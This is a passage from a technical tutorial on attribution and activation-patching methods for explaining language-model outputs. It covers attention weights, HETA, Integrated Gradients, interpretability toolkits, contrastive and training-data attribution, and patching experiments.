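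Attention weights are convenient to use as explanations because the model already computes them, but this use is disputed. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued against it, having found that in text classifiers built on recurrent networks, they could often change the weights a great deal without changing the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the model's actual weights can still be relevant even if other weights give the same prediction, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one requires of an explanation.

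Attention weights in a transformer can also mislead because they don't reflect the size of the value vectors they multiply. For example, a weight of 0.7 on a value vector of length 0.1 would contribute less than a weight of 0.2 on one of length 2. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) add in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that combined attention scores often miss influence that travels through the MLPs and the residual stream.

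Later work suggests that attention weights are informative once calibrated. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, which treats the weights of different heads as separate predictors and learns how to combine them to predict the effect of removing a source. Its attributions are about as good as those of methods that need much more computation. AT2 learns from actual removals which heads to count, so its results don't justify using a plain average over heads.

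### Second-order effects

HETA, the method that Pramanik and colleagues propose, targets cases where the gradient is close to zero but a larger change would still affect the output. Its score for token $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

$M_i$ estimates how much attention-weighted information flows from the token to the position of the prediction. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the target's log-probability, using its second derivatives (the Hessian matrix). $I_i$ measures how much the whole distribution over next tokens changes when the software masks the token. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both default to 0.5. Because no term can be negative, the score cannot show that a token made the output less likely.

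Second derivatives can in principle capture interactions. For $x_1 x_2$, the only non-zero second derivatives are the mixed ones, which equal 1. But the estimator in the main text of the HETA paper keeps only second derivatives within a single token's embedding, so it would return zero for both $x_1$ and $x_2$ if they belonged to different tokens. A definition in the appendix includes the mixed terms, so anyone using HETA to study interactions should check which version the code computes.

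Pramanik and colleagues report large gains for HETA over nine other methods, but these gains need independent confirmation. On one benchmark with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, HETA scored 10.3 on a measure of how strongly predictions respond when tokens are perturbed according to their attributions, and the next-best method scored 2.05. Their other main result is hard to accept because the reported HETA scores, 4.25 to 5.10, exceed the measure's maximum of 1. The measure subtracts the share of attribution on irrelevant text from the share on the relevant evidence, and all shares add up to one. The labels marking the relevant evidence came from GPT-4o and GPT-5, although parts of the paper call them human annotations.

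The full method took 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, and 1,230 seconds at 2,048 tokens. Approximating the Hessian cut the time for the 512-token texts to 330 seconds, with a small loss of quality.

### Choosing the reference input, steps and units

The reference input can change the result as much as the method does. If the product starts from (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 2 and 3, which add up to the new difference of 5. If it starts from (0, 3), the scores are 6 and 0, because an input that equals its reference value scores zero. For text, common choices are an all-zero embedding, a padding token or a mask token. None of these is truly neutral, and a zero embedding corresponds to no word. Deleting words has a similar problem, because it can leave an odd sentence such as "The capital of the state containing is". A sensible precaution is to repeat the analysis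 with a second reference input and rely only on conclusions that hold with both.

For Integrated Gradients, the completeness residual shows whether there are enough steps. One can start with 20 steps and keep doubling until the residual is small and the ranking is stable. On mixture-of-experts models, the residual may never settle, which the next section covers.

When a word spans several tokens, the user has to choose how to combine their scores. Suppose "Dallas" is split into two tokens with scores of 0.5 and −0.2. Their sum is 0.3, their mean is 0.15, and the sum of their absolute values is 0.7. Only the plain sum preserves completeness. Taking the mean shrinks the scores of words with more tokens, and using absolute values hides that one token lowered the output.

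Single words are a good unit for a short prompt, and sentences or paragraphs for a document. Larger units need fewer runs of the model but can hide the detail that matters. In an example from *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini decided not to recommend a restaurant to a customer who disliked raw meat. Scores for whole sentences picked out the right two sentences, but did not show whether the model had used the fact that steak tartare was the only dish on the menu. After a user marked the relevant phrases as separate units, the scores showed that it had, and their measured fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes MExGen, a method that automates this by scoring large units first and then subdividing some of them.

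The table compares the methods' results on the running example and the computation each one needs, where $d$ is the number of units and $n$ is the number of steps.

| Method | Scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ | Model runs | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6, 6 | 1 forward, 1 backward | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | 3, 3 | $n$ forward, $n$ backward | Gradients |
| AttnLRP | 3, 3 | 1 forward, 1 backward | Weights and activations |
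| Occlusion | 6, 6 | $d + 1$ forward | Token probabilities |
| SHAP | 3, 3 | $2^d$ forward, or a sample | Token probabilities |
| LIME, ContextCite | 3, 3 (equal weights, no penalty) | One forward per sample | Token probabilities |
| Attention weights | Not defined | 1 forward | Attention weights |

A backward pass also takes a lot of memory because the software has to keep the intermediate activations. For a long document, a perturbation method may therefore run on hardware that lacks the memory for a gradient method.

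### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test checks whether the high-scoring parts matter. The software removes parts one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and reruns the model after each removal until little or nothing is left. If the ranking is good, the probability of the original output falls early. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the parts in the same order, so the probability should rise early. The result of each test is summarised by the area under the curve of probability against the number of parts removed or restored.

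In an invented example, deleting "Dallas" might cut the probability of "Austin" from 0.94 to 0.10, and also deleting "capital" might cut it to 0.02. A ranking that began with "The" and "of" might leave it above 0.9 after two deletions. The results mean little without such a comparison, so running several random orders is also worthwhile. Nguyen did this for Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts model. The attributions beat random orders on 91% of the generated tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test, even though the scores did not satisfy completeness.

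A small area under the deletion curve is good in tools that plot the probability, but a large area is good in tools that plot the change in the prediction, such as CafGa. CafGa plots this change against the percentage of words removed rather than the percentage of units, because large units alone could otherwise make a ranking look good.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues add a test that uses the size of the scores as well as their order. They remove random sets of sentences, add up the scores of those that remain, and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the output. This test detects when a method finds the most important sentence but misjudges all the others.

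All these tests favour methods that work by removal. Occlusion removes each part in turn, so it always finds the single part whose removal lowers the output most. The tests also run the model on text with parts removed, where it may behave in ways it never would on a normal prompt.

### What attributions cannot tell a user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that when a method is complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are, a positive score doesn't reliably show that increasing an input would raise the output, and a score near zero doesn't reliably show that the input doesn't matter. People often read scores in both of these ways. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the reference output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each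 input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

A case with one input shows why. Let the input be 1 and the reference input 0, and compare

$$f(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2.$$

Both functions equal 0 at the reference input and 1 at the real one, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. Yet raising $x$ to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.88. The score measures the total change in output between the reference input and the real one, so it doesn't show how the output responds to small changes near the real input.

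The theorem extends this to many inputs. A user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how a model responds to small changes in one input, and sees only the attribution. Then for any decision rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the rule correctly accepts and correctly rejects the second hypothesis, in the worst case over the possible models. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. The proof takes two models that behave in opposite ways near the input and adjusts them elsewhere until their attributions match. The adjustment requires a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, and a reference input outside the neighbourhood of the original input.

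A worst-case result might not matter in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could reveal if a model was sensitive to an input, and in which direction to change that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simple gradients and LIME did better on some of the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The study didn't test language models, so how often attributions mislead people who use them on those models is an open question.

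Despite the theorem, gradients still correctly describe the effect of a sufficiently small change, and most methods still work on linear models. Completeness also still correctly describes how the scores divide the difference from the reference output. Most importantly, the theorem doesn't affect direct experiments. Someone who wants to know whether the model would still answer "Austin" without the word "state" can delete the word and run the model again. Broader questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs, with a guarantee of no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided that the model's output cannot change too abruptly.

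### Inseq, Captum, Interpreto, ICX360 and CafGa

Five open-source toolkits cover most of these methods, though none of their published method lists includes AttnLRP for language models.

| Toolkit | Methods | Models | Built-in tests | Documented state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inseq | 11, including Integrated Gradients, LIME and attention weights | Hugging Face text generators, including translation models | None | Version 0.6.0, 2024 |
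| Captum's language-model interface | Gradient and perturbation methods, including Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP | PyTorch models | Yes | Interface added in 2023 |
| Interpreto | 10, plus a concept pipeline | Hugging Face classifiers and text generators | Deletion, insertion | In active development, 2026 |
| ICX360 | MExGen, CELL, Token Highlighter | Hugging Face models and models behind an API | Perturbation curves | Released 2025 |
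| CafGa | KernelSHAP on units the user marks | OpenAI models, or local ones through a Python package | Deletion, insertion | Released 2025 |

Interpreto is a good place to start with an open model. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, provide four perturbation methods and six gradient methods behind one interface, and Poché and colleagues presented the library at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, in July 2026. Scoring the Dallas prompt by occlusion takes a few lines once the model is loaded:

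```python
from interpreto import Occlusion, plot_attributions

explainer = Occlusion(model, tokenizer)
scores = explainer.explain(
    "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", " Austin")
plot_attributions(scores[0])
```

The library scores whole words by default but can also score tokens or sentences. A typical attribution requires 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient computations, which takes seconds on a small model. Its concept pipeline, built on nnsight, searches for recurring patterns in activations and is covered in later sections.

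Inseq uses Captum for some calculations and adds methods designed for text generation. The most useful is contrastive attribution, which explains why the model favored one token over another. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", where the score to explain is the probability of "barking" minus that of "crying". Since both words fit the grammar, the comparison isolates the role of "dog". For the Dallas prompt, the logit of "Austin" minus that of "Sacramento" would highlight "Dallas" more than "capital". Inseq also runs on models compressed to 4 or 8 bits per weight, which helps on graphics cards with little memory.

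Captum suits projects that already use it for other PyTorch models. It scores the log-probability of a complete output, so it cannot work with a service that returns only text. ICX360's MExGen method works with such a service by removing parts of the prompt and measuring how similar each new answer is to the original. According to Wei and colleagues, MExGen's modified LIME outperforms Captum's standard version with the same number of model runs. CELL, another method in ICX360, searches for a small edit to the prompt that changes the answer in a chosen way, such as making it contradict the original. Token Highlighter, which needs gradients, can examine suspected jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It scores which parts of the prompt make a reply such as "Sure, I'd like to help you with this" more likely.

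CafGa lets users define the units themselves. It requests ten answers from the model for every altered prompt, and the standard SHAP setting allows up to $2d + 2{,}048$ altered prompts for $d$ units. With 20 units that would be 20,880 answers, so the interactive version limits the number according to the time available. In a small study by Boyle and colleagues, four experts compared explanations people had made using CafGa with those from two automatic methods, and rated the human-made one most helpful in 64% of cases. These ratings are evidence that the explanations are plausible to people. The deletion and insertion curves beside each explanation help test whether it also reflects what drove the model's output.

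Each package's latest release date and supported version of Transformers are worth checking before use. A quick way to test an unfamiliar implementation is to run it on a function with known scores, such as the product above.

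## Deciding what an attribution to generated text explains

If a model continues a prompt containing "Dallas" with "Austin, on the Colorado River", the word "Colorado" could reasonably be attributed to either the user's "Dallas" or the model's own "Austin".

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for a generative model have no fixed meaning until the researcher has made five choices, which together form an "Attribution Contract":

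- The score is the number to explain, such as the logit, probability or log-probability of "Colorado".
- The conditioning is whatever stays fixed. A fixed token remains in the input at its real value, but the method doesn't vary it and gives it no score.
- The output is the text to explain, which can be one token, a phrase or the whole answer.
- The generation process is how the model produces text. Most models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills in the positions over several rounds.
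- The eligible features are the parts that can receive a score, for example the prompt alone, or the prompt and the generated tokens.

### Mistaking the model's own words for the prompt

In Nguyen's main example, a model translates "The dog is black." into French as "Le chien est noir". If all earlier tokens can receive attribution, most of the attribution for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words strongly limit what can come next. If the researcher fixes the French words and attributes only to the prompt, most of it goes to "black". Both results are correct and come from the same model, text and method. The researcher can also explain the whole French sentence from the prompt, using the sum of the French tokens' log-probabilities as the score.

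A developer who confuses these questions may try to fix the wrong problem. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and an attribution over all tokens gives most of the credit to the preceding words of the summary and little to the source document. The developer might conclude that the document played no part in the error, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. To find which parts of the document contributed, the developer has to hold the summary fixed up to the error and score only the document. The first analysis might justify changing how the model generates text, while the second might reveal a confusing passage in the source.

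Nguyen measured the size of the problem by applying Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open mixture-of-experts model that answered 120 questions from a public dataset in at most 16 tokens each. When every token could receive attribution, 29% went to the model's own words, 25% to the question and 10% to the system prompt, which holds standing instructions. The remaining 36% went to the chat template, much of it to the start token.

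When Nguyen fixed the generated tokens, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed as well. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.63, and on average about half of the top five tokens were different. The researcher therefore has to run the attribution again rather than just hide the scores of the generated tokens in an existing result.

### Logits, probabilities and expert routing

The choice of score matters even when the output is a single token. In Nguyen's experiment, the rankings for the logit and the log-probability had a correlation of 0.57, those for the logit and the probability 0.62, and those for the log-probability and the probability 0.47. The gradients show where the differences come from. For a token $w$ with logit $z_w$ and probability $p_w$,

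$$\nabla \log p_w = \nabla z_w - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v, \qquad \nabla p_w = p_w \nabla \log p_w.$$

Unlike the logit, the log-probability depends on the scores of competing tokens. At any single input, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by the factor $p_w$, so a plain gradient method ranks the prompt tokens identically for both. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path on which $p_w$ changes. Using the probability gives more weight to points where $p_w$ is high, so the rankings diverge.

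In a mixture-of-experts model, the researcher also has to decide whether to fix the choice of experts. As Integrated Gradients moves from the reference input to the real one, the router may switch experts, which makes the output jump. Gradients don't capture these jumps. On 60 of the questions, the median completeness residual, the share of the output change that the scores fail to account for, was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Nguyen then recorded the experts chosen for the real input and reused them at every step, which cut the residual at 200 steps to 17%. With the experts fixed, however, the scores no longer include a word's effect on which experts the router selects.

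For a diffusion model that replayed the order in which it had originally filled in positions, the residual also mostly shrank with more steps. This model differed from OLMoE in size, architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generation process.

The rankings did well in the deletion tests described earlier even when the residual was large, and the size of the residual was only weakly correlated with the result (−0.26). Deletion tests have to match the question too, so they should remove only eligible tokens and rescore the original text instead of generating a new answer.

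These figures come from a single-author paper that used one attribution method and very short answers. In a long answer, the generated tokens would far outnumber the prompt tokens, so their share could be quite different from 29%. The distinction between the questions follows from the way models reuse their own output, so it doesn't depend on these measurements.

### Why "Austin" and not "Houston"

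An attribution can also explain why the model chose one token over another, as in Inseq's contrastive attribution. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) found that ordinary attributions often give the highest score to the word just before the prediction. That word rules out ungrammatical continuations but doesn't explain the choice among grammatical ones. Contrasting the prediction with another grammatical word removes the part of the attribution that the two words share.

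In an invented example, deleting "Dallas" from the prompt lowers the logit of "Austin" by 4.0 and that of "Houston" by 3.8. Deleting "capital" lowers "Austin" by 3.0 and raises "Houston" by 0.5. "Dallas" therefore has the larger effect on the logit of "Austin", but "capital" has the larger effect on the difference between the two logits. Austin's lead over Houston shrinks by 3.5 without "capital" and by only 0.2 without "Dallas", because both cities are in Texas but only Austin is its capital.

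A contrast also settles part of the choice of score. Softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, so

$$\log p_{\text{Austin}} - \log p_{\text{Houston}} = z_{\text{Austin}} - z_{\text{Houston}},$$

and logits and log-probabilities give the same attribution.

Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo with sentences in which one word determines the correct grammar, such as "teenagers" in "Many teenagers were helping themselves". Contrastive scores identified that word better than ordinary scores, which didn't always do better than random numbers. In a separate study, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient-times-input scores and 65.6% with contrastive ones. The gain is small, and choosing between two words favours contrastive explanations.

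Real errors are harder to analyse. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected failures of small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first token where the answer went wrong and an alternative that would have corrected it. They required the model to prefer the wrong token by more than one logit. The table gives the share of failures with a token pair that met these conditions.

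| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% |

Most failures could not be used, either because no single replacement token would have corrected the answer or because the annotators could not agree on where it first went wrong. Even among usable pairs, the input scores sometimes gave no indication of the error. This happened in 23 (40%) of the 57 cases from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus for which Tan and colleagues give counts. If those cases are typical, input attribution helped to explain roughly one failure in seven on these three benchmarks. Tracing the scores through the model's hidden layers explained some of the other cases, but a substantial fraction of the mathematical errors remained unexplained.

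When the method worked, it most often showed that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. For example, when asked for a Shakespearean travel plan without commas, the smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls," with a comma at the end. The word "commas" in the instruction did not make the comma less likely in this model, but it clearly did in a larger one.

In a separate test on 60 failures, masking the highest-scoring tokens (1.7 on average) always stopped the wrong token from being the top prediction. This confirms that those tokens influenced the wrong prediction, though the new top prediction was not necessarily correct. Whether a set of scores "explains" an error is partly a matter of judgement. Two annotators agreed in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before they discussed their definitions, and in 88% of cases on EvalPlus afterwards.

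### Following influence through earlier steps

An attribution that holds the generated tokens fixed misses any effect the prompt had on the output through those tokens. "Dallas" led to "Austin", which led to "Colorado", but a prompt-only attribution for "Colorado" includes only the direct effect of "Dallas". In a chain of reasoning, most of the prompt's influence on the answer may pass through intermediate steps.

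In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) developed a method called CAGE to recover this indirect influence. (The nodes of their graphs are pieces of text, whereas other researchers use "attribution graph" for graphs of internal features.) CAGE first applies an ordinary attribution method to each generated token or sentence, scoring all the text before it. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one for each generated piece. It then multiplies the scores along each path back to the prompt and adds up the products.

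Suppose that "Austin" gets 0.6 of its attribution from "Dallas" and 0.4 from "capital", and that "Colorado" gets 0.7 from "Austin", 0.1 from "Dallas" and 0.2 from "capital". These numbers are invented. The totals for "Colorado" are

$$\text{Dallas: } 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.52, \qquad \text{capital: } 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.48.$$

The direct scores alone would have put "capital" ahead. If $A$ is the matrix of all direct scores, the general formula is

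$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $A^2$ covers paths with one intermediate step, $A^3$ covers paths with two, and so on. The series ends because each token depends only on earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. CAGE did better than direct scores in every deletion test, with average improvements of 11% to 16% in the results they summarise. They also measured coverage, the proportion of relevant sentences that received a roughly equal share of the attribution, on maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. Coverage was still far from complete. With deletion as the underlying method, it rose from 0.26 to 0.44 for Llama 3 8B, out of a possible 1.

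The main advantage for long reasoning is that a researcher can compute the matrix once and then trace any step back to the prompt without running the model again. Removing weak links from the graph also leaves a readable outline of the steps leading to the answer. But errors in individual links compound along a path, and the experiments used fairly short reasoning. Dropping negative scores hides cases where one step counted against another. Rescaling each step's scores to sum to one also attributes the step entirely to the text, even when it depends on a fact the model learned in training.

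### Attribution to training documents

The model learned that Austin is the capital of Texas from its training text, so a researcher may want to attribute the answer to training documents instead of the prompt. Prompt attribution holds the model's weights fixed, whereas attribution to training documents concerns how the output would differ if different training text had given the model different weights.

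The direct test is to retrain the model without a document, which is impractical for every document in a large collection. Influence functions estimate the result from gradients. For a training document $d$ and an output $q$,

$$I(d, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d),$$

where $L$ is the loss, which is low when the model gives a text high probability. The gradients are with respect to the weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A document scores highly if changing the weights to predict it better would also make the output more probable.

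The influence formula is an approximation, as a model with one weight shows. Trained on 1, 2 and 6 to minimise half the squared error, the model learns their average, 3. Removing the 6 and retraining gives 1.5, a change of −1.5, but the influence estimate of the change is $\frac{1}{3}(3 - 6) = -1$. The gap shrinks as the number of examples grows. For language models, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that the formula also assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does, and that $H$ is far too large to invert exactly.

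Text matching does not use gradients. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches for word-for-word overlaps between a response and the training data of OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish that data. It keeps the longer and more unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. A sorted index lets it search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per response.

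If OLMoTrace finds a sentence about Austin in the training data, the model had an opportunity to memorise it. The match doesn't show that the model memorised it, or that the answer would change if that document were removed from the data. Liu and colleagues caution against reading matches as causes. Exact matching also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly on code passages longer than 15 tokens after the variables were renamed.

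Influence functions aim to identify the training documents that caused an output, but until recently they were often worse than keyword search at finding the documents that state a fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew exactly which documents had taught the model each fact. TRAK, a leading gradient method, ranked about 90% of the correct documents at the top when there was one document per fact, but under 10% when there were 50. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced this share almost to zero. BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

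Part of the trouble was the usual loss, $-\log p$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1 - p)\,\nabla\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right),$$

so a token that the model predicts with a probability of 0.99 has its gradient multiplied by 0.01. The tokens that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute very little. Yu and colleagues removed the factor $1-p$ and scored each document by its highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. The two changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. The first change also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where retraining without the selected documents had up to 4.9 times the previous effect. These are the most encouraging recent results for gradient methods, although the controlled tests used fine-tuning on a small collection, not the trillions of tokens of pretraining.

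Sindlinger and colleagues studied pretraining directly, with GPT-2-type models and up to 5.6 billion tokens. To check that a model had learned a grammatical pattern or fact from the examples containing it, they removed all those examples, trained a second model on the rest, and compared the two. They then tested whether influence functions would pick out the removed examples. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact. Those that did not may not be mistakes, since models also learn from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Dai and colleagues in which removing highly influential sentences without the target pattern hurt accuracy more than removing random sentences.

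Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train the model slightly towards and away from its own output and record which training samples become easier or harder to predict. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves training passages similar in meaning to the output. This can find paraphrases, but it does not show that those passages caused the output.

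Software for these methods includes *dattri-LLM* (2026), which is built for large models, and Bergson, the open-source library that Sindlinger and colleagues used. Because the methods can disagree, a person could pick whichever one supports a desired claim, such as a claim about whose work a model relied on. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) discusses this risk. A sensible minimum is to report results from both a gradient method and keyword search and, if the model is small enough, to retrain it without the top-ranked documents.

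## Changing activations to test cause and effect

Activation patching is the main technique for testing whether an internal component affects the model's answer. It copies the component's activation from one run into another.

### Copying an activation between matched prompts

Patching needs two prompts that differ only in the respect under study. In the running example, the original prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The altered prompt has "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", so a capable model answers "Sacramento". The two city names should have the same number of tokens, or the positions after them won't line up. The procedure has four steps:

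1. Run the original prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the altered prompt and record the logits of "Austin" and "Sacramento".
3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the original run.
4. Record the two logits again, then repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other components of interest.

Let $D$ be the logit of "Austin" minus that of "Sacramento". The normalised effect of the patch is

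$$E = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{altered}}}.$$

If the value is 3.0 for the original prompt, −2.0 for the altered one and 1.0 for the patched run, then $E = (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.6$, so the patch restores 60% of the difference between the two prompts.

Some patches have a known result, so they are good tests of the code. Copying the residual stream at every position of one layer must give exactly 1, because the later layers then receive the same input as in the original run. Copying it only at positions before the city name must give 0, because the tokens there are the same in both prompts.

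Patching tests only the effect of what differs between the prompts. Both prompts are in English and have a capital city as the answer, so copying an activation from one to the other does not change that information. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching activations rather than simply deleting them.

A researcher can test whether the activation at "is" carried the state or the finished answer by copying it from the Oakland question into a different one, "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is". If the model answers "Los Angeles", the activation carried the state, and if it answers "Sacramento", the activation carried the finished answer.

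### Restoring, breaking and ablating

The procedure above tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the original answer in a run that would otherwise give a different one. Copying in the opposite direction, from the Oakland run into the Dallas run, tests whether the component is necessary for "Austin". These two tests, which many papers call denoising and noising, can give different results for the same component.

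Suppose the altered prompt changes both "Dallas" and "capital". Restoring only the information about the state cannot bring back "Austin", because the model also needs the information that the question is about a capital. Breaking either piece of information would stop the model from answering "Austin". Restoring one part at a time therefore misses the parts that a behaviour needs together, while breaking one part at a time finds them all.

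The reverse happens when either of two parts is enough on its own. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to reach "Austin" both from memory and through the intermediate step "Texas". If each route could produce the answer alone, breaking one would change nothing, while restoring either would bring the answer back. Restoring also succeeds for any late component that has already collected the results of earlier steps, so it can reveal very little about those steps.

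Ablation needs no second prompt, but its results are harder to interpret.

| Intervention | Value put in | What a large effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring | From the original prompt, into the altered run | The component is enough to bring the behaviour back |
| Breaking, or resampled ablation | From an altered or random prompt, into the original run | The behaviour needs what the component carries about this prompt |
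| Mean ablation | The component's average over many prompts | The behaviour needs the component to depart from its average |
| Zero ablation | Zero | The behaviour needs some part of the output, possibly a constant part |

Suppose a head adds between 4.9 and 5.1 to one dimension of the residual stream on every prompt. Setting the head's output to zero removes about 5 from that dimension and may wreck the prediction, even though the head carries almost no information about Dallas. Mean ablation changes the dimension by at most 0.1.

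Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the embeddings of its key words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping in similar words. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise made the middle MLP layers look two to five times as important at their peak as word swaps did.

To find the reason, Zhang and Nanda studied a simpler task, in which GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "After Mary and John sat down, John passed the salt to" and should continue with "Mary". Three "name mover" heads normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name. After noise was added, they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other, which suggests that the noise disrupted the heads as well as removing information. Swapping words avoids this disruption, and Zhang and Nanda recommend it wherever a suitable replacement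 word exists.

### Choosing the location and the measure

Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching the residual stream at each layer and position first, then attention and MLP outputs, then single heads and finally neurons. Some researchers patch several adjacent layers together, which can exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. When Zhang and Nanda patched windows of three, five and ten MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Such a result applies to the whole window and is weak evidence about the layer at its centre.

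The logit difference is usually the best measure because it changes gradually and is unaffected by components that raise both answers' logits equally. Probability changes less evenly, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the altered prompt had already cut the probability of the correct name to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and the probability measurements did not reveal a head known to work against that name.

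The logit difference can also make damage to the model look like partial recovery. In the invented example above, if a patch damages the model so that it gives both cities the same logit, the difference rises from −2.0 to 0. The normalised effect is then (0 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.4, although the patch restored nothing. Looking at the two logits separately reveals the damage, because the logit for "Sacramento" falls and the logit for "Austin" doesn't rise.

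Controls also help. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) is a good example. In tests on three small open models, it chose the layers on 128 questions and tested them on 512 others. It patched in both directions and compared each patch with a random change of equal size and with an activation replaced by itself. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) set in advance how large an effect had to be to count, and required the same patch to have little effect on prompts where the information should not matter.

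### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream. If patching head A changes the answer, A might act on the output directly, or it might supply information to a later MLP that produces the answer. Path patching distinguishes these cases by letting the change in A reach only one chosen target.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the edit is simple. If $a$ is A's output in the original run and $a'$ its output in the altered run, B receives

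$$h_B - a + a'$$

in place of its usual input $h_B$, while every other component keeps its original input up to that point. The software recomputes B and lets B's new output continue through the model. If the answer changes, the connection from A to B matters. Replacing A's contribution only at the final unembedding tests the direct route instead. Testing every pair of components takes far more runs than testing every component, so researchers normally reserve path patching for a shortlist. The later section on circuits covers software that automates the search.

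### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. A 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

$$\Delta \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M,$$

where $M$ is the measure, such as the logit difference, and $a$ and $a'$ are the component's activations on the two prompts. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each prompt pair, however many components there are.

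The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly between $a$ and $a'$, but attention often violates this assumption. For example, if a head attends to two positions whose scores differ by 8, the higher-scoring one gets a weight of 0.9997. If the altered prompt makes the scores equal, that weight falls by 0.50, but the gradient at the starting point is so small that the estimated fall is 0.003. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

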